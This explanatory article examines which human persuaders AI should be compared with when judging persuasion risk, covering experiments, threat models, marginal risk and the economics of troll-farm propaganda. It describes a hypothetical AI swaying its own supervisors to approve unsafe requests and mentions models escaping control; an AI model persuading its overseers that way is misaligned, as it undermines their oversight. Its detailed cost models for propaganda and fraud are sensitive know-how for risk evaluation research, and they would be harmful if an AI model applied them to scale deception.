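# Which human persuaders to compare AI with when judging persuasion risk

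## What a human comparison tells us about AI persuasion

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly text chatbots, to change what people believe or do. Researchers, AI companies and regulators worry that it could sway elections, make fraud easier or let an AI system win over its own overseers. To judge the danger, they usually compare the AI with people, because societies already have some idea of the damage human persuasion can do. These people are called the human comparison group, or human baseline, and the judgment depends a good deal on who is in it.

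In an invented example, a conversation with an AI moves opinion on some policy by 8 points on a 100-point scale. A random member of the public moves it by 5 points, and a champion debater by 8. A propaganda worker, meaning someone a government pays to post and send messages on its behalf, costs a hundred times as much per message as the AI.

The same experiment, with the same correct arithmetic, can support different verdicts depending on which people the AI is compared with. Compared with the random person, the AI looks alarming because it is 60 percent more persuasive. Compared with the debater, it looks like nothing new, because anyone with enough money could already have hired someone just as good. Compared with the propaganda worker, the 8 points hardly matter, because a government that buys 10,000 messages today could get a million from the AI for the same money. It might persuade more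 people even if the AI were somewhat worse than the workers, provided that people read the extra messages.

### Persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" in a wide sense to mean influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This sense includes rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It also includes manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a kind of manipulation.

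Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, count as persuasion any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anybody intended it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. So two people who call an AI "highly persuasive" may mean quite different things, and one of them may not mean it as a criticism.

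The line is also harder to draw in a real conversation than in theory. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while shaming the client's body. Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips, peer pressure and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement) among the everyday examples. It notes that one influential definition, manipulation as hidden influence, doesn't fit some of these well, since a guilt trip is usually easy to notice.

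Most fear about persuasive AI is about manipulation, but the usual experiment measures persuasion by any means. One reason is that researchers may not ethically do real harm to their participants, so they cannot test directly whether a chatbot could talk someone out of their savings. Instead, they use a small bonus and a fictitious investment fund. The other reason is that a rating scale measures how much someone changed but not why. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people. They called their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of belief or behaviour, whether the means were fair or manipulative.

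The researchers looked for manipulation separately, using another AI model to search the transcripts for eight tactics such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3 percent of the model's responses contained at least one of these tactics when the researchers instructed it to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when they gave it only a goal. But participants in the two conditions did not differ significantly in how often they changed their beliefs. (In finance and health, instructing the model to manipulate did raise at least one of the belief measures.) Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. The size of a persuasive effect is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI tried to manipulate people.

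False claims also make it harder to separate persuasion from manipulation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that the training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An experiment that its designers describe as a study of persuasion can therefore contain a fair amount of false information, which is one element of manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it.

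### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

A persuasive effect is the average change in attitude or behaviour that a persuader causes. The experiments on political opinion mostly follow the same steps, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give a clear example. Participants first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then assigned each of them at random to a persuader, human or AI, or else to a control group. Those with a persuader discussed the policy in text, typically for about 14 minutes. Those in the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject. Afterwards everyone rated the proposal again. In its simplest form the calculation is one subtraction:

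persuasive effect = average final rating with a persuader − average final rating in the control group

Suppose that both groups in the invented example start at an average of 50, and that the people who talked to the AI finish at 59 and the control group at 51. The AI group rose by 9 points, but the effect is 8, because the control group rose by 1 without anyone trying to persuade it. Ratings can change like this because people answer a question a little differently the second time or think it over in between. People who volunteer to argue with a chatbot might also be unusually easy to persuade, but random assignment spreads them across both groups. Researchers also adjust for the first rating, so that differences in where people started add less noise to the estimate.

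The result is in percentage points, which are easy to misread. An eight-point shift may mean that everybody moved slightly or that a few people moved a long way, not that 8 percent of people changed sides. Simon's example of a 10-point shift is someone mildly opposed to beer who, after talking to a barman, feels lukewarm about it but still prefers white wine.

The number also doesn't show how long the change lasts or whether anyone acts on it. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and found that between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained. Most people worry about what persuasion leads people to do, and an attitude score is only a proxy for that. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments on behaviour as well as attitudes,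 partly because findings about attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour.

The control group and the human comparison group are different, though both can be called the "baseline". Researchers measure the AI's effect against the control group. Human persuaders are an extra arm of the experiment, and their effect is measured against the same control group. In the invented example, the AI scores 8 and the random person 5, so the AI's advantage over the person is 3.

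### Counterfactual and ceiling

Whether the 8 or the 3 matters depends on who, if anyone, would have done the persuading without the AI. Estimating this counterfactual is one of two uses of a human comparison. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* explains the idea with drug trials. The same drug can look good against a placebo and useless against the treatment that patients would otherwise have received. Similarly, the invented AI adds 8 points per conversation if the campaign would otherwise have contacted nobody, 3 if it would have sent an ordinary volunteer, and nothing if it really would have sent a champion debater.

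The same thing shows up in the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, where some people read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking with it. Conversation beat the message by 2.94 points, or 41 percent, which implies an effect of roughly 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. A campaign that would have sent the message anyway therefore gains about 3 points per person by switching to conversation, not 10. Even that assumes that as many people will sit through a political chat as will read a short text, which Tappin doubts.

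*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the field, raises the possibility that AI might have a negligible marginal impact, because advertisers, political campaigns and governments have been refining their persuasion techniques for a long time. This is a fair point where those professionals already target the same audience, but a much weaker one where nobody had thought the audience worth paying people to persuade. In that case the AI replaces no one, so its whole effect is new.

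People often do not know what the AI is replacing, and Tappin acknowledges that good descriptive evidence is hard to collect. This gap also matters in law, because the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems that cause people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that settles what "otherwise" refers to.

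The other use of a human comparison is to mark a ceiling. A ceiling comparison tests the AI against the best available humans to show how far its ability extends, without implying that it would replace them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, sets out four rough levels: the median human, the median professional at their own task, the best humans alive, and persuasion meaningfully better than any human's. If an AI reaches one of the higher levels on a task, we can reasonably infer that it would also beat people at the lower levels on that task. Failure is less informative, because an AI that loses to a champion may still be good enough to do the work of a thousand hired commenters.

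Confusing the counterfactual with the ceiling can lead us to underestimate or overestimate the risk from AI. In the invented example, the AI may add risk even though it only ties with the debater, because hardly any propaganda office would have employed a debater. The tie is still rather striking as a ceiling result, but treating a ceiling result as a forecast can overstate AI's effects in practice. Linch accepts that AI has beaten expert persuaders in text experiments, but still puts its persuasive ability, broadly understood, somewhere between the median human and the median professional, because its visible effects in the world seem so much smaller than the experiments would suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reads the same experiments and likewise finds no sign of comparable persuasive power outside them.

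### Three groups of human persuaders

Three kinds of people are serious candidates for the comparison, and the random person in the example is not one of them. Random people are a convenient first benchmark because researchers can recruit them easily, but someone planning to deceive a population or defraud a pensioner would not normally choose helpers at random.

Cheap propaganda workers post, comment and send messages in bulk. They typically serve an influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does. One of their tasks is astroturfing, flooding a forum with posts so that a view looks more popular than it is. No single message needs to be very good, so comparing AI with these workers is mostly a matter of comparing price and volume.

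Skilled operatives work on chosen targets, often one at a time. Examples include a fraudster who courts a lonely widower for months and an intelligence officer who recruits a source. They study the person, win trust, adjust when something fails, and may lie throughout. To compare AI with them, researchers would have to test whether it can get a particular person to do a particular harmful thing, perhaps over weeks. That is very different from slightly shifting a stranger's rating of a policy in 15 minutes.

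Elite persuaders are the people at the top of some persuasive trade, such as champion debaters, leading negotiators and exceptionally persuasive politicians. They are the natural choice for comparing AI with the best human persuasion. But they are few and their time is expensive, so they are rarely the counterfactual, meaning the persuader someone would have hired if they hadn't used AI.

### Threat models and capability thresholds

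To choose between these groups, an evaluator needs a threat model, which describes a possible harm, including who acts, on whom, by what steps and to what end. "A foreign government runs thousands of false accounts for a year to convince voters that their election was rigged" is specific enough to show who would have done the work without AI, while "AI could manipulate voters" is too vague. Small changes in the description matter. Akbulut and colleagues instructed their model to manipulate in one condition and only gave it a goal in the other because they wanted to match different threats. The first condition matches a deliberate manipulator, and the second matches an operator whose instructions look innocent.

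The comparison group can also determine when safety rules apply. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company or regulator requires extra safeguards for a model, and some AI companies have written thresholds for persuasion. Suppose one company sets its threshold at "more persuasive than an ordinary person" and another at "more persuasive than the best humans". The invented AI, with its 8 points, crosses the first threshold but not the second. Neither threshold accounts for the hundredfold difference in cost, which matters if the companies fear a flood of cheap propaganda.

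## How to choose the comparison from the harm in question

A good comparison starts from the harm and works back to the people who would otherwise cause it. Many organisations are badly placed to do this. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that most don't systematically list the ways in which someone could misuse their systems. Without such a list, it is tempting to compare the AI with whoever is easiest to recruit. Six questions, taken in order, usually lead to a better choice:

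1. Who is the actor?
2. Who is the target?
3. What change counts as success?
4. Who does this work today?
5. What limits them: wages, skill, access to the target, or the limits of human ability?
6. Would anyone have persuaded these people otherwise?

The first three questions make up the threat model. The actor's skill matters because the same AI can help one user a lot and another not at all. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises AI companies' thresholds because they often leave it unclear whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. The definition of success matters just as much, because a one-point shift across an electorate might decide a close election, but a finance officer who trusts a fraudster one point more and still refuses to pay has lost nothing.

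The fourth question identifies which humans to compare the AI with, and the evaluator should judge them by their actual performance. The fifth determines what to measure. If wages are what limits the actor, AI adds danger by being cheap, so the evaluator should compare cost per message. If skill is scarce, the evaluator should compare success per target. If even the best people cannot do what the actor wants, the evaluator needs to know the largest effect the AI can achieve.

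Sometimes a persuader's main obstacle is reaching the target, and then testing persuasiveness reveals little about the risk. A foreign agency whose false accounts keep failing a platform's identity checks gains little from a more eloquent model. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than expert humans in typed conversation, but they list such checks among the barriers that may reduce its impact.

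The answers also show whether the worry is about substitution or uplift. Substitution means that AI does work people already do, at lower cost or on a larger scale. To test for it, an evaluator compares the AI with the workers it would replace. Uplift means that AI lets an actor persuade better than they could without it. The test for uplift compares actors who have AI with similar actors who don't. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes uplift studies this way.

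### Four threat models

The table works four cases through the questions. The answers are typical ones, and a more detailed description of the harm could change them.

| | A state floods social media | A criminal deceives a finance officer | A campaign talks with voters | An AI argues with its supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Government propaganda office | Fraudster or gang | Party or allied group | The AI system itself |
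| Target | Anyone who reads the posts | One employee who can send payments | Voters in one contest | The few people who can restrict it |
| Success | A view spreads, or looks popular | A payment goes out | Votes or turnout change | Supervisors approve something they should refuse |
| Who does it today | Hired posters | Skilled fraudsters | Canvassers, volunteers, senders of mass texts | Nobody |
| Main limit | Wages | Skill | Wages, and voters' willingness to talk | Unknown, as no human does this job |
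| Anyone otherwise? | Yes, on a smaller scale | For rich targets, often; for small ones, rarely | Depends on the voter | No |
| Comparison | Cheap propaganda workers | Skilled operatives | Canvassers for some voters, nobody for others | Elite persuaders, as a ceiling only |
| Measure | Cost per message | Success per target | Success per target, and number reached | Largest achievable effect |

In the flooding case, what the evaluator needs to measure depends largely on what the state wants. If the state only wants a view to look popular, the posts achieve much of that just by being there, and a persuasion score hardly matters. If it wants to change minds, the evaluator has to know the effect per post as well as the price. Either way, the AI only has to be about as good as the people it replaces. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described this sort of danger when it compared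 a model of ordinary human persuasiveness to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". The comparison assumes that wages are what limits propaganda, which people dispute because readers' attention may limit it more.

OpenAI put "typical scams or spear phishers" at the same level. (Spear phishing means sending fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient.) But fraud against a finance officer has a different bottleneck, because thousands of passable messages are of little use if the officer expects a convincing explanation of why a particular supplier has changed its bank details today. The natural comparison is with fraudsters who can already give such an explanation, and the measure is how often they get the money.

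Whether the AI brings uplift or substitution here depends on the criminal. For a beginner, the evaluator should ask how much AI closes the gap between the beginner's success rate and a skilled operative's. For an expert gang, AI may mostly help by letting it work on fifty companies at once. That could expose small firms that experts used to ignore because the likely takings didn't justify weeks of preparation.

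The campaign case already exists. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, describes platforms that train bots to sound like a candidate and hold personalised text conversations with thousands of potential voters at once. None of the three groups of human persuaders fits this case well, because the people who do this work today are ordinary canvassers and volunteers who work openly and legally.

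Hackenburg and colleagues tested professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. In typed conversations about policy, the canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI moved it 5.9 points more than they did.

A campaign, though, needs people's votes on a particular day. When the researchers surveyed people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its lead over human persuaders had fallen to 1.5. An AI conversation in the spring may therefore have very little effect on how someone votes in the autumn.

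The last case differs from the others because no human does the job now. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems with misaligned objectives, meaning goals their developers did not intend, could sway the people who audit them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) generally measures risk against a world without language models, but notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI have no such baseline.

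The most persuasive humans are still a useful comparison here. If a champion debater can talk supervisors into approving an unsafe request, an AI that beats champion debaters probably can too. If the supervisors refuse, that is mildly reassuring, but the AI may be more persuasive than the debater and may have far longer to try.

### Marginal risk

Behind all these comparisons is the idea of marginal risk, the risk that something adds to what was there already. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied it to open models, whose weights (the numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. They asked how much these models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. In its general form:

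marginal risk = risk with the AI − risk in the baseline

A hypothetical fraud shows how marginal risk differs from a persuasion score. A gang makes 100 attempts a year to trick finance officers, succeeds in 2 percent of them and takes £50,000 from each success. The expected loss is the number of attempts times the success rate times the loss per success, or £100,000 a year. If AI doubles the success rate, the loss rises to £200,000, so the marginal risk is £100,000. Suppose instead that the AI is only half as convincing as the gang, succeeding in 1 percent of attempts, but lets it make 1,000 attempts a year. The loss is then £500,000 and the marginal risk is £400,000, four times that of the more persuasive AI.

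The result is more useful as an amount than as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, "twice as persuasive" is uninformative unless the reader knows what the persuasion does and how often.

In Kapoor and colleagues' six-step framework, the analyst identifies the threat, including the actor and the actor's resources; establishes the existing risk; establishes the existing defences; looks for evidence of marginal risk; considers how easily defences could adapt; and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The six questions above cover most of the first two steps, but they leave out defences, which can change the answer completely. A filter that catches a fraudulent email may catch it whether a person or a model wrote it. If a company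 releases large payments only after phoning a number it already has on file, a better-written email won't help the fraudster much.

Kapoor and colleagues then assessed seven published analyses of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The ones on spear phishing and disinformation, the two closest to persuasion, both lacked an account of existing defences and evidence of marginal risk. Their conclusions may still be right, but the analyses alone could not show that open models had made anything worse. The framework's designers acknowledge that it doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also left AI takeover scenarios out of the analysis, so the framework offers little help with the AI that argues with its supervisors.

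### When the right comparison is nobody

Some people have no human persuader for the AI to replace. Fortune (2024) quoted Jennifer Warnke, a lifelong registered Republican in Arizona who had begun to receive campaign texts, as saying that "for years nobody ever called me". In those years, any effect a persuader had on her would have been new. Another Arizonan, Morse Lawrence, complained of being bombarded with texts. These two anecdotes don't show how common either experience is, but they do suggest that a single campaign can face both situations in the same state. The right comparison can also change over time. By 2024 Warnke was getting texts, so an AI conversation with her would now be compared with a text rather than with no contact.

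For a mixed audience, the evaluator can estimate what share would have talked to a human persuader anyway and subtract only that part:

added effect = AI's effect − (share whom humans would have reached × human effect)

Based on the canvasser results, the AI adds 5.9 points per conversation if canvassers would have reached everyone in the audience, 11.4 if they would have reached a fifth, and 12.8 if they would have reached no one. Even a rough estimate of this share is useful, because the share can matter more than the exact skill of the humans in the comparison.

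An experiment's control group doesn't always show what happens when nobody tries to persuade people. The neutral chat that Hackenburg and colleagues used comes close. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards deliberately chosen to favour one option, so their results show what a conversation with the AI adds to a one-sided leaflet. They probably understate the AI's effect on people who would otherwise have seen nothing.

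The comparison with "nobody" is also easy to misuse, because there may be a good reason why no one has persuaded these people. AI may remove the obstacle if it was the cost of labour, but perhaps not if they don't want to talk. Deseret News (2026) reports that a political committee hired the company Convos to message more than 1 million voters in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, and that this led to more than 10,000 AI conversations in under three weeks, or roughly one per hundred people. Even if we generously assume that each conversation produced the full 12.8-point shift, the average shift across everyone who got a text would have been about 0.13 points.

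People could also have done this work. Conversations in the experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, so 10,000 of that length would take about 2,300 hours, or three weeks of full-time work for about 20 people. A well-funded committee could have hired that many people, but a poor one could not, so the right baseline depends on the actor's budget as well as on the voters.

### Existing AI as a moving baseline

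Once capable AI is widespread, an actor's alternative to a new model is often an older model rather than a person. A propaganda office that already runs a free model on its own computers will not go back to hiring writers just because one company holds back its next release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Purely human persuasion is also becoming awkward to study. Hackenburg and colleagues had to disable copying and pasting to stop their human persuaders from pasting in AI-written text.

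However, the existence of another model is not enough to support this argument. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list three conditions for it to hold in cases of misuse. Bad actors must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For example, a fraudster may have heard only of the most famous chatbot, or may use one model to research the victim and another to write the messages.

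Other harms need no bad actor and grow with the number of users. If a popular assistant nudges people towards bad decisions, the harm is no smaller because an obscure rival does the same, since the two affect different people. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that further training after release can weaken a model's safety protections, so a comparison made on release day can become outdated and does not settle how much harm follows.

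A more serious objection is that a moving baseline lets risk grow unnoticed. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* calls the idea of marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* argues more carefully that every model can look safe compared with those already available while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

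If a rule allows any model whose persuasive effect is at most 1 point above that of the best model available, ten releases can raise the effect by 10 points without any company breaking the rule. If the allowance is 10 percent instead, the increases compound, and ten releases can multiply the effect by about 2.6. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially.

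Comparing AI models with one another also raises a problem of responsibility. Williams and colleagues describe a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. AI companies make much the same defence when each points to the others' models.

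The objection is a good reason not to use a moving baseline alone. But if the three conditions hold, a moving baseline, set by the model's real competitors, is still the right comparison for the narrow question of what would change if a company withheld this particular model. A fixed baseline from before capable AI was widespread is the right one for judging whether AI persuasion as a whole has become too dangerous, and whether banks, platforms and election authorities need better defences.

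An evaluator can report both figures and label them. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least make clear which baseline they use. Some documents use both. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, defines added harm from misuse relative to a world without generative AI, but also takes rival models into account when judging whether a release is acceptable. As more people write with AI's help, it will get harder to take new measurements of the fixed baseline. Evaluators may have to rely on existing results, such as the canvassers' 6.9 points.

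For an AI that argues with its supervisors, the existence of a rival's model is a weak justification even for the narrow decision, because each model adds to the total risk. Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the probability that one escapes.

### Two common mistakes

Beating laypeople does not prove that AI is an unprecedented threat, though people often treat it as proof. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points, with nearly three times their effect. The experiments also included elite debaters and people selected through a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and the AI's lead over the debaters was 4.6 points. A state or a campaign could always have hired someone more persuasive than a random stranger, so the 8.2-point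 lead overstates what AI newly offers it.

Here the AI also beat the experts, which supports a claim that something is new about AI persuasion, at least in typed conversation. Earlier studies that compared AI only with online crowd workers could not support that claim, however large the AI's margin.

The opposite error is to treat an AI's loss to experts as proof that it is safe. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version of the AI limited to human message lengths and typing speeds. It did no better than debaters who moved opinion by 9.7 points after about 8 hours of paid preparation and then about 8 hours of coaching against the AI. If it had instead lost to them by 3 points, its effect of 6.7 points would still have roughly matched that of the professional canvassers, who cost £140 an hour in the study and can hold only a limited number of conversations a day. An operator could run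 thousands of copies of the AI at the same time.

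## Mass influence campaigns and the cost of propaganda workers

A government that wants a million comments under news articles hires people who write quickly for a few dollars an hour, rather than canvassers at £140 an hour, and accepts that most of the comments will be mediocre. The low-paid writer is therefore the natural human comparison for this harm. An AI that writes equally mediocre comments for less money already helps the government, which can keep the savings or publish more.

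There is good evidence that AI can write as well as propaganda workers. It is less clear whether their wages make up enough of a campaign's costs for this to matter much.

### The work at the Internet Research Agency

The best-documented employer of such writers is the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran false social media accounts aimed at Russians and foreigners. In February 2018 a US grand jury indicted it for interfering in American politics, and the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* reproduces the indictment. Prosecutors alleged that the agency employed hundreds of people and had departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. By July 2016 more than eighty employees worked on the American project, posting in day and night shifts to suit US time zones. Managers gave them lists of American holidays to help make the false accounts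 look real.

The agency set its writers quotas. BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia's Troll Army Hit America* describes plans, leaked in 2014, that set a daily workload of 50 comments on news articles, at least three posts on each of six Facebook accounts, and 50 tweets. Global Voices (2015) translated another leak, which contains the rules for blog posts. A post counted only if it used certain keywords in its headline and text, included a picture or video, and had at least 700 characters on the day shift or 1,000 at night.

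Much of the writing was poor, which makes it a low standard for an AI to meet. In DIIS's *My life as a troll*, the journalist Lyudmila Savchuk, who worked at the agency undercover for two months in 2015, recalls that employees almost never read the articles they commented on. They scrolled to the bottom and typed whatever opinion their instructions called for. An early recruit told a reporter about copying text from Wikipedia and said that "nobody upstairs reads our posts," according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Most of the comments in English were barely coherent, and the leaked documents show that the agency's own staff noticed American readers took pro-Russian commenters for ideologues or paid commenters.

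But some of the agency's work took more skill. Two employees toured the United States in June 2014 to gather intelligence, and by 2016 many of the agency's social media groups had hundreds of thousands of followers. A low-paid commenter is a poor stand-in for whoever built those groups, though a fair one for the people who filled quotas.

Reports differ on what Russia's troll factory paid its workers. Nextgov's *Russia’s Troll Factory Also Paid for 100 Activists in the US* (2017), citing an investigation by the Russian magazine RBC, puts writers' pay at about 55,000 rubles a month, then roughly $1,000, and managers' at 120,000. Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory’s U.S. operations* (2017) summarises the same investigation but puts pay in the US department at 80,000 to 120,000 rubles, a range that may leave out the ordinary writers.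 In Meduza's *An ex-St. Petersburg troll speaks out* (2017), a former employee gave a lower figure of 50,000 rubles a month, or $870, for 12-hour shifts with two days on and two days off. That comes to about 180 hours a month, or a little under $5 an hour.

The agency's total budget was much larger than these wages suggest. According to the FBI agent David Holt's affidavit against the chief accountant (Holt (2018), in *Criminal Complaint*), Project Lakhta, the wider operation to which the agency belonged, spent about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. But this money also paid for work aimed at Russia, Ukraine and the European Union, and it covered rent, servers, advertisements and payments to activists as well as salaries. If all 90 people on the US desk at its peak had earned a writer's $1,000 a month, their wages would have come to about $1.1 million a year.

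### Musser's cost model

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used wages and quotas like these to estimate what language models could save a propagandist. In the model, employees stop writing posts themselves. They review drafts by an AI and publish the usable ones, perhaps after a light edit. Five quantities determine the cost:

| Quantity | Range | Where the range comes from |
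|---|---|---|
| *w*, hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | Press reports and job adverts for Russian operations |
| *L*, posts a person writes per hour | 5 to 25 | Quotas at the same operations |
| *α*, how many times faster reviewing is than writing | 2 to 10 | Studies of programmers using AI |
| *IC*, cost of generating one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | Prices of commercial models in 2023 |
| *p*, share of drafts that are usable | 0 to 100 percent | Left open |

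A handwritten post costs *w*/*L*, the hourly wage divided by the number of posts per hour. For a post that starts as an AI draft, the formula is:

cost per usable post = (*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p*

The first term in the brackets is the wage for reviewing one draft, and the second is the price of generating it. Dividing by *p* accounts for the drafts the reviewer throws away. AI saves money when the result is below *w*/*L*. Since generating a draft costs very little, this is roughly when *p* is greater than 1/*α*. For example, if reviewing is four times as fast as writing, AI saves money once more than a quarter of the drafts are usable.

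Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges. On average, a human-written post cost $0.44, and AI began to save money when about 25 percent of its drafts were usable. The 95 percent interval for that threshold is wide, from 12 to 51 percent, mostly because Musser was so unsure how much faster reviewing a draft would be than writing one. With 75 percent of drafts usable, the cost of producing posts fell by a little over two thirds, and a campaign of 10 million tweets saved about $3 million. The savings estimate is also uncertain, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

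Campaigns of this size exist. Musser estimates from data Twitter released for 2018 to 2021 that operations linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey each posted at least 15 million tweets. But AI would have saved little labour in some of these operations, because they were already heavily automated. For example, many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts were automated quotations from the Quran.

For a state, $3 million is not much money, about a quarter of what Project Lakhta spent in a year. It would be more worrying if the operator kept its budget and bought three times as many posts, which a two-thirds cut in the cost per post would allow.

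Musser also used the cost model to examine whether AI companies could raise the cost of propaganda by catching and banning the people who produce it. If a company's language model produces usable drafts 75 percent of the time and the only alternative is writing by hand, the company would have to detect about 4 percent of the drafts to make a propagandist stop using it. But if the propagandist can switch to an open model with 70 percent usable drafts, monitoring can add at most about $740,000 to the cost of 10 million tweets.

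### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a writer earns $10 an hour and produces 10 posts an hour, so each post costs $1. If the same person instead reviews AI drafts at a rate of one a minute, each review costs $10 ÷ 60, or about $0.17. If a quarter of the drafts are usable, it takes four reviews on average to find one, so a usable post costs $0.67. If 80 percent are usable, it takes an average of 1.25 reviews and the cost falls to $0.21.

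The break-even share is the value of *p* at which a usable post costs exactly $1:

($10 ÷ 60) / *p* = $1, so *p* = 1/6

The same answer follows from the time alone. Writing a post takes six minutes and reviewing a draft takes one, so the reviewer can reject five drafts out of six and be no slower than before. The wage drops out of the calculation, which means that the break-even share is the same for a $2 writer as for a $50 one. The wage affects only how much money the operator saves. (The example ignores the price of generating drafts. At one cent each, the break-even share would rise from 16.7 to 17.7 percent.)

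| Usable share of drafts | Cost per usable post | Posts for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $1.67 | 600 |
| One sixth | $1.00 | 1,000 |
| 25 percent | $0.67 | 1,500 |
| 50 percent | $0.33 | 3,000 |
| 80 percent | $0.21 | 4,800 |
| 100 percent | $0.17 | 6,000 |

Going from 25 to 80 percent usable drafts cuts the cost by 46 cents, while going from 80 to 100 percent cuts it by only 4. By then nearly all the cost is the reviewer's time, so the operator can save much more only by doing without the reviewer. Musser put the cost of a fully automatic post at between 0.06 and 2.4 cents at 2023 prices, compared with 44 cents for a handwritten one. Musser thought then that most campaigns would still want a person to check the posts, except perhaps those meant only to distract people. Models have improved a great deal since, so an evaluator of a current model should probably spend less time on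 whether its drafts are usable and more on whether an operator could let it post unsupervised.

If each AI post is half as persuasive as a writer's post, the operator needs two AI posts to get the same effect. At the 80 percent share, two cost $0.42, which is still less than half the price of one post by a writer. But this assumes that doubling the number of posts also doubles the number of readers, and reaching more readers is much harder than producing more posts.

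### What the model leaves out

Musser's model covers only the cost of producing text. A campaign also needs false accounts that survive a platform's checks and ways to put its posts in front of people. Musser notes that the accounts often cost more than the writing. If accounts and distribution add $1 to every post in the invented example, the total at the 80 percent share falls from $2 to $1.21, a saving of 40 percent instead of 79.

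The agency's records suggest that such costs could be large. BuzzFeed News' *New Leaked Documents Show Russian Trolls Targeting Obama, Harry Potter Fans* describes an internal report on a $75,000 trial of commenting on American websites in the spring of 2014. In about six weeks, the team left about 2,500 comments and sent 1,220 tweets. If the team spent the whole budget, each comment or tweet cost about $20, 45 times Musser's average. Part of the money went on other output, and a new team is probably slow, but two writers who met the quota of 50 comments a day could have produced all the comments in that time.

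If the team consisted mostly of writers who fell far short of their quotas, Musser's 44 cents is too low and AI would save more than the model predicts. AI would save less than predicted if most of the money went on managers, equipment and accounts. The totals alone don't show how the money was divided, so anyone using this comparison should look for a breakdown of an operation's full spending, not only its wages.

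Operators also have a cheaper option than paying someone to write each post. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes "CopyPasta" campaigns, in which many accounts share a single handwritten message, so each extra copy costs almost nothing to write. Musser replies that the reported quotas probably already include copied posts, so the average cost per post reflects them. This seems reasonable for an operation that mixes copied and original posts. But if an operator would otherwise have pasted the same message everywhere, AI saves hardly any wages. Its benefit is varied wording, which makes it harder for a platform to spot that the accounts belong together.

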